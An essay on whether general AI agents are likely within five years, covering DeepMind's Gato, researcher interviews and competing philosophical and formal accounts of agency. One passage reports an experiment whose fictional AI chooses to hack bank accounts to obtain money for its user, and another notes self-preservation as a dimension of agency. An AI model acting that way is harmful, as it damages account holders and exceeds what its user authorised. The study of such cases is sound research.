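# Whether general AI agents could arrive within five years, and what agency requires of a system

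## What does the claim say, and what would make it true or false?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in its surroundings to bring about some outcome. Examples include a program that books flights and the controller of a robot arm that sorts parcels. Most such systems do a narrow range of work. A general agent would be a single system that pursues goals across most kinds of work people do, including work it wasn't trained for. Researchers disagree about how soon anyone will build one, and some think a truly generalist AI with any notion of agency is unlikely within five years.

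The claim has no known canonical author. It ranges from nearly a truism to a bold prediction, depending on what "truly generalist", "any notion of agency", "unlikely" and "within five years" mean. Most of the competing readings had already appeared in a 2022 dispute over a system named Gato, and following that dispute requires a few technical ideas.

### From language models to agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. During training, developers adjust the weights until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of writing. To produce new text, a program draws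 a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process.

A language model on its own produces only text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The harness puts a goal and a list of tools into the model's input. The model's output may include a request to search the web or run code. The harness carries out the request, appends the result to the input and calls the model again, until the work is done or a limit stops it. Without this loop, the model has no chance to check its work. *On agentic generalist models* starts from a remark by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who compared the usual one-pass way of using these models to making someone type an essay without backspacing.

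A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. The policy π(a | h) gives the probability of action a after the history h of everything the system has observed and done so far. Developers can train a good policy in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record an expert and adjust the policy until the expert's actions become probable. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that no expert has shown, but it needs a computable reward.

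### Gato and the "generalist agent"

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented in May 2022. Gato is a single network of about 1.2 billion weights, built like a language model and trained on 604 tasks. DeepMind converted all the training data into tokens, including words, patches of images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints. About 85% of the training mix came from recordings of control tasks, most of them made by specialist reinforcement-learning agents, each trained for its own environment. Gato learned by imitation. It was trained to predict text and recorded actions, but not images or sensor readings, so it learned what an expert would do next without learning to predict what it would observe next.

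Gato runs in a loop much like a harness. The operators supply a demonstration of the task they want. The environment then returns an observation, the network produces an action that changes the environment, and the cycle repeats. In that limited sense Gato is plainly an agent, and it uses the same weights to play video games, caption images, hold conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Most multi-game systems of the time used one design but had separately trained weights for each game.

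Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of the specialist that supplied the recordings. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size that Reed and colleagues trained on Atari alone did so in 44, so at this scale, training on a wide range of tasks reduced Atari performance. Gato's conversation was often superficial or wrong, as they acknowledged.

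Whether Gato counts as a "generalist" depends most on how it did on tasks it had not been trained on. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of its training. They had hoped that a demonstration in the input might be enough to teach a new task, but the network could take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative example. So they fine-tuned a smaller version of the network, training it further on a limited number of demonstrations of each new task, and compared different kinds of earlier training. Earlier training on the full range of training tasks worked best for balancing a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task. For collecting apples in a 3D maze, earlier training on other mazes alone did just as well. For Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do better than any of the others.

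Gato did better in a robot test. It had only seen red blocks stacked on blue ones. After fine-tuning on 500 human demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. Some of its earlier training had therefore carried over, though to a very similar task. In each of these tests, people, not Gato, noticed the gap, collected the demonstrations and ran the training.

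On 14 May 2022, Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior contributors, wrote in a Twitter thread reprinted by The Next Web, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" People who quote this usually leave out the list that followed, of what "scale" had to include: smarter memory, more kinds of input, new data and more efficient computation. He said solving those problems would deliver AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the breadth of a human mind). He gave no date, so someone could agree with everything he wrote and still think a general agent unlikely within five years.

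The thread was a reply to a columnist at The Next Web, who had compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than to one game that a person can play 600 ways. He argued that a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training. His comparison fits the boxing result well but the blue-on-green result poorly, because storing 600 old games doesn't make a console better at a new one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the scaling approach, objected that Gato was unreliable and had "moments of brilliance coupled with absolute discomprehension".

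Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University, said in the interview extracts collected in *Blake Richards on why he is skeptical of existential risk* that Gato's data still showed better transfer from training within a domain than from training across all tasks. The results on the four held-out tasks support him only in part, because the full mixture did better on two of them. Still, nothing in the Gato paper shows the broad transfer that a general agent would need. These results are weak evidence about the limits of later, much larger systems, because Gato had only 1,024 tokens of context and was small even for 2022. Its makers kept it small so that it could run fast enough to control a robot in real time.

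### What researchers were saying in 2022

In February and March 2022, just before the Gato dispute, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom had papers at two large machine-learning conferences. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains the first eleven conversations, and most of the others were released later. Gates asked whether and when there would be very general systems, "like a CEO AI or a scientist AI", but set no five-year window. About three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that such systems would come, and roughly a third of those chose the earliest band in the later tally of answers. That band ran from zero to fifty years, so the tally does not show how many expected such systems within five.

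In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist came close to the claim in tone, calling it "very unlikely" that existing technologies and approaches would produce a general AI. The neuroscientist expected that embodied agents, which learn and perceive at the same time, would be needed first, and guessed that it would take 50 years or more. The "very unlikely" statement is about methods and gives no date, so it could be true even if a general agent arrives early, provided developers change their methods quickly enough.

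David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher, leaned the other way in Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2 February 2022). He thought that in "something like five or 10 years" there would be expensive AIs that do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well compared with people. The five-year date is February 2027. He then said this was only the most likely value of a lopsided distribution, added perhaps 10 or 20 years, and said he was not happy with the estimate. He and the neuroscientist may still disagree less about the speed of progress than it seems, because competence in some domains is a much lower bar than general intelligence.

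### Four loose terms

**Truly generalist**, taken literally, means good at every possible task, and nobody could build such a system. Richards cites a theorem that no learning algorithm outperforms all others across all tasks. According to O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied after Gato's release that general intelligence exists and preferred the term "human-level AI". On this reading, the claim will always be true and is therefore uninformative.

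Two readings of "generalist" are worth arguing about. On the weaker one, a generalist handles many kinds of task. Gato's makers used the word in roughly this way, but nobody knows how many tasks are enough. O'Reilly's columnist asks whether the answer is thousands or millions, and whether anyone could list them. A system can also handle many tasks without being flexible. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* points out that MuZero, another DeepMind system, plays 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th if given one. On the stronger reading, a generalist can do nearly any task that a skilled adult can do, or can learn it about as readily as that adult did. This is more than any one person can do, since few surgeons can also wire a house. But the system need not know how to do every task at the start, just as an employer doesn't expect a new recruit to know the whole job.

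People switch between the two without noticing. A speaker on 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes a lot on AI, recalls a panel at which about seven of the ten members expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can do. Eight of the ten then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the coming decade. Someone could hold both views, but it is more likely that several panellists were predicting something well short of "everything".

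The word "any" makes the claim that a general system will not have "any notion of agency" stronger than it sounds, because a general system with even minimal agency would prove it false. Critics of existing systems usually mean a richer kind of agency, though not always the same kind.

Minimal agency is choosing actions, step by step, toward a goal that someone else has set. Gato's loop meets that description. Sustained agency is pursuing a broad goal for weeks or longer, in changing surroundings, without help. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) relies on the difference between the two when it argues that an AI might do almost any single cognitive task as well as a person, string several together, and still be "as dumb as a brick" in an office. Self-directed agency is forming and revising one's own final goals. The O'Reilly columnist finds this missing in AI. He observes that a child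 can refuse to do homework and a dog can refuse to sit, but no AI can say that it would rather play chess than Go.

A system can be an agent in one of these senses but not another, so an argument that conflates them fails. One reply to the post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* objects in a single sentence that the year's systems could not decide why they should generate one thing and not another, and that they could not pursue a goal in an unfamiliar domain. A system that worked for a month at whatever its owner asked would meet the second objection but not the first.

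In ordinary speech, **unlikely** covers everything from just under an even chance to almost none. If the yearly chance is constant, a five-year chance of 50% means about 13% a year, and a five-year chance of 10% means about 2% a year. A single outcome can't prove a probability wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% and another gives 60%. If the general agent arrives, the evidence favours the second forecaster by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the first by only 2.25 to one (0.9 against 0.4). So the claim can be reasonable when someone makes it and look bad later, or the reverse.

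The deadline in "within five years" depends on when the claim is made. A claim from the spring of 2022 expires in the spring of 2027, and one from the end of 2026 expires in December 2031. Someone who repeats the sentence every January makes a new claim each time, and the fact that it was not proved false in the early years is little evidence for the latest version. Whether the claim is true also depends on what counts as arrival. The first capable systems Duvenaud describes are costly and might each need a large data centre. Such a system would count if arrival means a demonstration that outsiders can check, but if arrival means wide use, that might come years after the deadline.

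### Six versions of the claim

Crossing the senses of agency with the two usable readings of generality gives six claims, and a different observation would settle each.

| | Many kinds of task | Nearly any task a skilled adult can do |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimal agency** | One system, with no retraining between tests, meets a professional's standard on goals of a few hours in a dozen unlike fields. | Testers draw secret tasks at random from all skilled work, manual work included. The system completes them about as often as people trained for each. |
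| **Sustained agency** | With one broad goal in each of several unlike fields, the system works for weeks while conditions change and nobody steps in. Independent judges accept the results as they would a professional's. | Employers put the system into posts picked at random across the economy. After some months, with no one rescuing it, it does as well as new recruits with the usual training. |
| **Self-directed agency** | Without instructions, in several unlike settings, the system settles on final goals that trace back to no prompt or designer's order, gives something up to pursue them, and revises them after experience. | The system shows the same behaviour and can also do, or learn to do, nearly anything that its own goals call for. |

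If the observation in a cell occurs before the deadline, the event described as unlikely in the claim has happened. Each test is harder than the one to its left, but not always harder than the one above it, because a system might choose its own goals but be unable to work on them for more than an hour.

Whether a system qualifies also depends on where the thresholds are set. Gato arguably qualified for the top left cell in 2022 if the bar is half of a specialist's score, but clearly did not if the bar is a professional's standard. Requiring manual work similarly raises the bar for the right-hand column, since a system that could do any desk job but could not lay bricks would fail there.

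The bottom row is the hardest to test. Training helps shape every goal that a trained system shows, so a sceptic can always say that the goal came from the developers. But upbringing and evolution shape human goals too, and few people conclude that humans have no goals of their own. Testers would have to decide beforehand which kinds of origin disqualify a goal from being the system's own.

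## What makes a system an agent?

Nearly every definition of an agent mentions action directed at a goal, but they differ on what else a system needs. Some require beliefs and desires, some only a sensor and a motor, and some a body that has to keep itself alive. A forecast about "any notion of agency" depends on which definition is used, because a thermostat meets the loosest one and no existing machine clearly meets the strictest.

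### Four accounts

Philosophers of action usually define an agent as something that can act intentionally. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) takes this definition from Markus Schlosser's encyclopedia article on agency. It adds that philosophers often explain intentional action as action caused by the agent's own mental states. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the example of a person reaching for a coffee cup. Her desire for coffee and her beliefs about what is in the cup cause her to reach. If a muscle spasm had moved her arm along the same path, she would not have acted.

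*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention, unlike a desire, is a commitment to a course of action, which narrows what the agent considers afterwards. Someone who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train stops weighing up every way of spending the morning and thinks about how to get to the station. AI researchers later designed programs on this model, with separate beliefs, desires and intentions.

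Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention some philosophers who dispute the standard view and think a person can act with no prior intention, for instance by jumping up to dance when music starts. Others distinguish levels of agency. A dog eats because it is hungry, while a person can ask why she eats under stress, decide she shouldn't, and make a rule for herself.

Computer scientists often use a much looser definition. In the 1995 edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors. This suits engineers because it covers both a robot arm and a program that trades shares. But it rules out very little, since even a doorbell can be viewed as sensing a finger and responding with a noise.

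The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) counts a system as having goals in a minimal sense if taking this stance helps to predict what it does. A chess program passes this test because "it is trying to capture the queen" can be a better guide to its next move than a list of its instructions. A pocket calculator fails because there is no state that it keeps seeking or restoring, so saying that it wants to get the sum right adds nothing to the prediction.

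Dung thinks that goals of this kind exist outside the observer's mind. A system with a goal reaches the same state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance, whether or not anyone is watching. But the usefulness of the stance depends on what else the observer knows. Someone with a thermostat's wiring diagram gains little by saying that the thermostat wants the room to be warm. Several formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to remove this dependence.

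Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde complained in 2009 that many definitions of agency rely on undefined terms. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives sensing, perception, action and goal as examples. Barandiaran and his colleagues proposed a minimal definition with three conditions, summarised in Wissuchek and Zschech's *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Individuality means that the system is distinct from its environment. Interactional asymmetry means that the system can start interactions with its environment, rather than only being acted on. Normativity means that the system acts by its own norms, and its behaviour can succeed or fail by them.

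A bacterium is a simple example of an agent. It has a membrane, it swims as well as drifts, and some of its movements help keep it alive while others don't. Wissuchek and Zschech interpret normativity more loosely, as behaviour that follows specific goals, and allow humans to supply those goals. This removes most of what separates a bacterium from software. They conclude that systems built on large language models show more agency than any earlier kind of AI.

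### From a yes or no to a profile

Several recent authors prefer to give a system a profile, with a separate rating for each of several properties, rather than a single verdict on whether it is an agent. Dung's main reason is that a verdict carries little information. For example, a chess engine falls into the same class as a table if only humans are agents, and counting almost everything as an agent groups a bacterium with a cat and a driverless car.

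Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, list seven capacities:

1. Representation: the system detects and represents features of its environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: it has or acquires goals, or some measure of value, and uses internal resources such as energy to pursue them.
3. Expectation: it combines what it represents with what it values, and so gives each available behaviour an expected value.
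4. Decision-making: it selects and starts a behaviour by comparing expected values, or by some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: it forms and carries out sequences of actions over time that serve its goals efficiently.
6. Learning: it notices when a situation or a result differs from what it expected, and revises its expectations.
7. Autonomy: it exercises the other six more or less without outside control or intervention.

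The capacities depend on one another. A system needs expectations to find out that it was wrong, and it needs goals to have a reason to prefer one plan to another. Together, the capacities let a system pursue a goal over time as circumstances change. Chai and Railton rate a sponge larva low on these capacities. It has only the beginnings of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. People have further capacities, including episodic memory, joint planning with others and the ability to regulate themselves by norms.

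Dung has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Each comes in degrees. For goal-directedness, the lowest degree is the minimal kind that passes Dennett's test. The higher degree requires the system to represent the value of outcomes separately from the links between actions and outcomes, and to combine the two. For an action a with possible outcomes o, it computes

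EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome after the action and V(o) is its value, and it picks the action with the highest total. A system that acts from habit has learned a value for the action itself and doesn't represent the outcome. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unpleasant. If the rat acts from habit, it goes on pressing for a while. If it is working toward the food, it presses less straight away.

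Dung defines autonomy as the ability to start acting without being prompted by someone else and, at a higher level, to rely more on what the system has learned than on what its designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world directly. Planning requires the system to have learned that some outcomes are worth having only because they lead to others. Intentionality, as in the standard philosophical view, is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks a system has this ability if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them.

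Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents along four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far the system acts without external direction. Efficacy depends on both the size of the system's effects and the kind of environment it works in, so a small effect on the physical world ranks as high as a medium-sized effect that people have to carry out. Goal complexity runs from a single direct goal at level 1 to goals the system generates for itself at level 5. Generality runs from one task to all human cognitive tasks.

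For the question of a general agent, the most important difference between the lists is how they treat generality. Only Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score it. Chai and Railton discuss specialist and generalist agents separately from their seven capacities, and Dung's list has no equivalent. A system could therefore rate very highly on either of those two lists and still do only one kind of work. Chai and Railton also make learning a capacity of its own, while Dung includes it in autonomy and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no scale for it. Only Dung makes acting for reasons a dimension. Efficacy is not one of Chai and Railton's seven capacities, but it is on both of the other lists.

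*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), on which Dung draws, gives a different list and deliberately avoids a yes-or-no definition. Its list includes underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without detailed instructions. A post on the Alignment Forum, *agency from a causal perspective*, counts eight dimensions and discusses self-preservation, which a satnav lacks though it is somewhat goal-directed. No experiment could show which list is right. An author concerned with regulation will want efficacy on the list, while a philosopher interested in moral status may care more about reasons.

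When agency is described as a profile, Dung calls one system "more of an agent" than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score systems on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. In that order, they give ChatGPT-3.5 levels of 2, 2, 3, 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools, 3, 3, 4, 3. By Dung's rule, Claude is more of an agent than ChatGPT. A Waymo driverless car gets 4, 4, 4, 2. It scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so neither is more of an agent overall.

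Profiles still need a threshold for agency. In Dung's view, a system with no goals isn't an agent, because the other four dimensions presuppose a goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also exclude anything that pursues no goal, along with anything that can't affect its environment.

### Four systems compared

The accounts differ widely on four familiar systems. A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room by wandering, and starts up now and then to check for dust. A chatbot, here a language model without tools, answers one question. A coding agent receives a bug report, reads the files, edits them, runs tests and tries again until the tests pass. The last three rows of the table use the profiles of Chai and Railton, of Dung, and of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in that order.

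| Account | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Chatbot, one question | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action caused by intentions | No. It has no beliefs or desires. | No, for the same reason. | Doubtful. Its internal states may not be beliefs or desires. | Disputed. Its plan guides later steps as an intention would, but may not be a mental state. |
| Perceiving and acting | Yes. | Yes. | Yes, if reading the question is perceiving and replying is acting. | Yes. |
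| Intentional stance | Barely. The wiring diagram predicts it as well. | Yes, for simple goals. | Yes, weakly. | Yes. "It wants the tests to pass" predicts steps that nobody listed. |
| Individuality, asymmetry, own norms | No. Its owner sets the norm. | No. It starts itself, but "clean" is its maker's standard. | No. It waits for a question, and its norms come from training. | No, unless a user's goal can count as its norm. |
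| Seven capacities | Almost none: one reading, one fixed response. | Low: a map, a goal, some learning, some autonomy. | Uneven: rich representation, but it only reacts. | High on most, especially planning and self-monitoring. |
| Five dimensions | Minimal goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy. | The same, with more autonomy because it learns. | Minimal goal-directedness only. | Goal-directedness and planning, with mostly digital efficacy. Acting for reasons is an open question. |
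| Four scales | Efficacy 3, goal complexity 1, generality 1. | Efficacy 3, goal complexity 2, generality 1. | Autonomy 2, efficacy 2, goal complexity 3, generality 3. | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 3. |

Only some of these verdicts come from the accounts themselves. Chai and Railton judge the vacuum cleaner and a motion-sensitive light switch, which is similar to the thermostat. Dung judges language models without tools. The bottom row's scores for the chatbot and the coding agent are those of ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a current coding agent might score higher. The other verdicts come from applying the definitions as written, and someone else might fill in a few cells differently.

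On Dung's account, the thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on both autonomy and efficacy. The chatbot is more intelligent, but that doesn't make it more of an agent in those respects. The thermostat turns on the heating directly, while the chatbot does nothing until someone asks, and its answer changes nothing until someone acts on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, give the chatbot some efficacy because its words can influence what people think and decide. If a chatbot persuades its user to sell a house, the two accounts differ on whether the chatbot has affected the world.

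The bottom row has no autonomy score for the two household machines because the scale doesn't suit them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted it from a scale for driverless cars, in which the driver hands over more of the work at each level. At level 1 a system automates a single task, and at level 5 it does all tasks without oversight. A thermostat meets both descriptions because it has only one task and does it unsupervised.

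Most people would say that the coding agent differs in kind from the thermostat. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, explains the difference by comparing the coding agent with software that already works much like a thermostat. That software compares the actual state of a group of computers with the desired state and applies a known series of corrections, following a policy that a developer wrote in advance. A coding agent works out a course of action that didn't exist before someone stated the goal, using tools and files whose behaviour no designer had modelled for that task.

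Foster acknowledges that the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so strictly speaking a coding agent also executes one policy. But that policy is so large that nobody could write out or foresee the behaviour it produces. A coding agent may therefore differ from a thermostat enormously, but only in degree.

### Whose goals?

Many people object that a system whose goals come from its user is a tool and not an agent. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within the rigid limits of objectives that people programmed into them. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (van Lier) similarly suggests keeping the word "agent"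 for systems that things can be "up to". By that standard the coding agent would not qualify, because it isn't up to the system whether to fix the fault.

Taken as a general rule, the objection excludes too much. A solicitor acts on a client's instructions, and a company director has to serve the company. Lawyers and economists call such people agents because they act on someone else's behalf, but they decide for themselves how to do it. Chai and Railton make a related point about driverless taxis. The passenger chooses the destination, but the service would be useless if she also had to specify every turn and every use of the brakes. The car has to form its own sub-goals, sometimes in a fraction of a second.

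An experiment suggests that when people judge who caused a harm, who chose the means matters more than who chose the goal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people in Britain and the United States one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated how far the user and the AI had each caused the losses, from 0 to 100.

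When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 82 on average and the AI 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI got 80 and the user 51. In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, and it got 78 and the user 48. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in causal ratings between the last two versions.

The result counts against the idea that a system must choose its own final goal before people see its actions as its own doing. It doesn't settle the philosophical question, because participants were asked to judge the cause of a fictional crime, not whether the AI was an agent. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants also rated a human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing.

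The objection is a good reason not to call current AI agents self-directed. A solicitor can drop a client or change careers, and she brought aims of her own to the job. Chai and Railton accept that people mostly supply the end goals of current AI agents, which are free to choose only their sub-goals and plans. They add that natural agents also revise their end goals, which makes them more flexible. But the objection doesn't show that current AI agents lack minimal or sustained agency, since both allow someone else to set the goal.

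### Life and consciousness

Some philosophers think that only living things can be agents, because only living things have norms of their own. An organism has to keep itself in working order or it dies, so events can be good or bad for it whatever anyone else wants. Nothing is good or bad for a thermostat in this way, because its owner decides what temperature is right.

Dung replies that an account of agency shouldn't rule out machines in advance. If a machine behaved and functioned exactly like a person, it would be implausible to say that the person acts and the machine doesn't. A definition that excludes every machine also can't describe how machines differ from one another. This second argument is about the definition's usefulness, so it need not persuade someone who thinks life is essential to agency. Dung allows that researchers might one day discover a link between life and agency,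 and objects only to building it into the definition.

Companies and public institutions are a harder case for the biological view. Chai and Railton point out that a company can pursue goals, own property, outlive all its members and be held responsible for breaking the law, without having a single mind. A defender of the biological view can reply that a company's agency comes from the living people in it, but this seems less convincing when the company pursues something that none of them individually wants.

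In one tradition, autonomy means that an organism maintains itself. In another, which comes from Kant, it means self-governance. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) tries to keep what is attractive about the biological view by modeling autonomy as a form of authenticity, which does not require a system to be alive or conscious. A machine could in principle meet this standard, but it would have to do much more than what a user asks.

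None of Dung's five dimensions of agency requires a system to be conscious. His reason is practical, since there is no agreed test for consciousness. If agency depended on it, we couldn't say whether a chess engine has goals without first settling the harder question of whether it is conscious. He leaves open whether an unconscious system could reach the top of every dimension.

Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that existing AI agents have subjective experience. They also say that nobody knows whether a machine would need consciousness or emotion to solve as wide a range of problems as people do. If it would, unconscious systems should keep failing at some kinds of work, and tests could detect those failures without measuring consciousness.

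### A diluted word

Researchers have complained about the word "agent" for decades. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes a 1995 warning that it might become a "noise term". She compares two recent papers from the same prominent AI conference that both use the word in their titles. In one, the agents are language models in a hierarchy that makes medical decisions together. In the other, they are systems trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek in a simulated environment. These systems are so different that a benchmark for one kind would be almost useless for evaluating the other.

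The word "agentic" has the same problem. Wissuchek and Zschech use it for systems that have agency to some degree. Ranisch and Salloch use "AI agent" for a single system that performs specific tasks, and "agentic AI" for a network of such agents that pursues complex goals. A highly independent coding system working alone would be agentic in the first usage but not in the second. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of the Canadian AI consortium IVADO, Facal (2026) describes a wider gap between AI researchers, who often speak of agents without assuming any subjectivity or strong moral responsibility, and philosophers, who typically mean more by the word.

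The confusion also affects government purchasing. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares how large companies define AI agents. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while the consultancy McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a generative model for a sonnet has already used a rudimentary agent. If a defence ministry asks for "agentic capabilities" without defining them, one supplier could deliver a chatbot and another a system that acts on its own, and both would have met the request.

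Bent wants a minimum standard for calling a system an agent. The system would have to change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue adaptable goals through multi-step planning, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. The coding agent would probably pass if it keeps its notes between sessions, and the vacuum cleaner is borderline. The thermostat would fail because it doesn't plan, and Bent excludes basic chatbots outright.

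Her complaint is fair, but it matters more to buyers and forecasters than to researchers. AI has advanced a great deal despite thirty years of disagreement about the word, because a paper that describes its system in detail doesn't need the label. Buyers and forecasters need to know what counts as an agent. Suppose in 2031 a system runs office projects for months at a time on goals its owners set. Someone who follows Foster would say an agent had arrived, while someone who follows Formosa and colleagues could say it was still a sophisticated tool.

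Forecasters can prevent this by naming a profile in advance. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, a reasonable choice would be level 4 for autonomy, goal complexity and generality. Such a system could do all its tasks independently in certain circumstances, balance many subgoals and operate in most human cognitive domains. By their scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools was one level short on both autonomy and generality. However, the levels are only ranks, so moving up one level could take a year or several decades.

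## Can agency be measured, and do current systems pursue goals?

Scores such as "level 4 autonomy" depend on judgement, so two careful people can score the same system differently. Several research groups have looked for something closer to a measurement, with rules that give the same answer whoever applies them to a system's behaviour. Others have tested whether language models pursue the goals people give them. An incident in July 2026 added evidence that no experimenter had planned.

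### Would it act differently if the world did?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects and it had some way of finding that out. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers minded higher prices less. A rock that happens to block a pipe may reduce the flow of water as well as a valve would, but it is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

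They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. Cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it meant to only 75% of the time and slides the other way the rest. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it heads right, and 0.30 if it heads left.

A mouse that heads right may want the cheese that is usually there, or it may always turn right. An experimenter can test this by changing the environment and giving the mouse enough trials to notice. One change is to put the cheese mostly on the left, so that heading left becomes the better choice. A subtler change is to leave the cheese mostly on the right but make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. The mouse then does better by heading left. If it changes direction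 in both cases, its behavior depends on where its movements lead, and it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify, under certain assumptions, which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

A thermostat fails this test. Suppose an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test.

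The same goes for most game-playing systems trained by reinforcement learning. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so it would keep capturing pieces even if the rules changed to make captures lose points. Training under the new rules would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, while the finished network generally doesn't. Kenton and colleagues admit that this may seem inconvenient, but they think it correctly reflects that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

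Whether a system passes depends largely on whether it can find out about the change. A person passes easily because someone can tell her that the heater now cools, which no one can tell a thermostat. A language model has fixed weights, like the game player, but a sentence in its input may be enough to change how it uses a tool, in which case it can pass. In their Alignment Forum post on the causal view of agency, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow a ranking from Dennett, in which agents adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest class, because people can teach them some things in the prompt and because they learn so much from human writing in training.

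### Goal-directedness in bits

The causal test gives only a yes or a no. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the answer can also change when a modeller describes the same system with different variables. The paper instead proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well Dennett's intentional stance, applied to one particular goal, predicts what a system does.

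The calculation starts with a utility function U, which says how much the system is supposed to value each outcome. For every average level of success that is possible, there is one or more policies that reach that level and are otherwise as random as they can be. These policies stand for agents that want U and have varying degrees of competence. The score depends on how much better the best of them predicts the system's real behaviour than a blind guess does:

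MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's real policy and π′ is one of the model policies. D is a decision, Pa is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, each model policy picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where a higher β means a more competent agent.

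The simplest example is another mouse, this time on firm ground. Cheese is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, and the mouse sees where it is before going left or right. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 50%, at random | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| Never | 1 |

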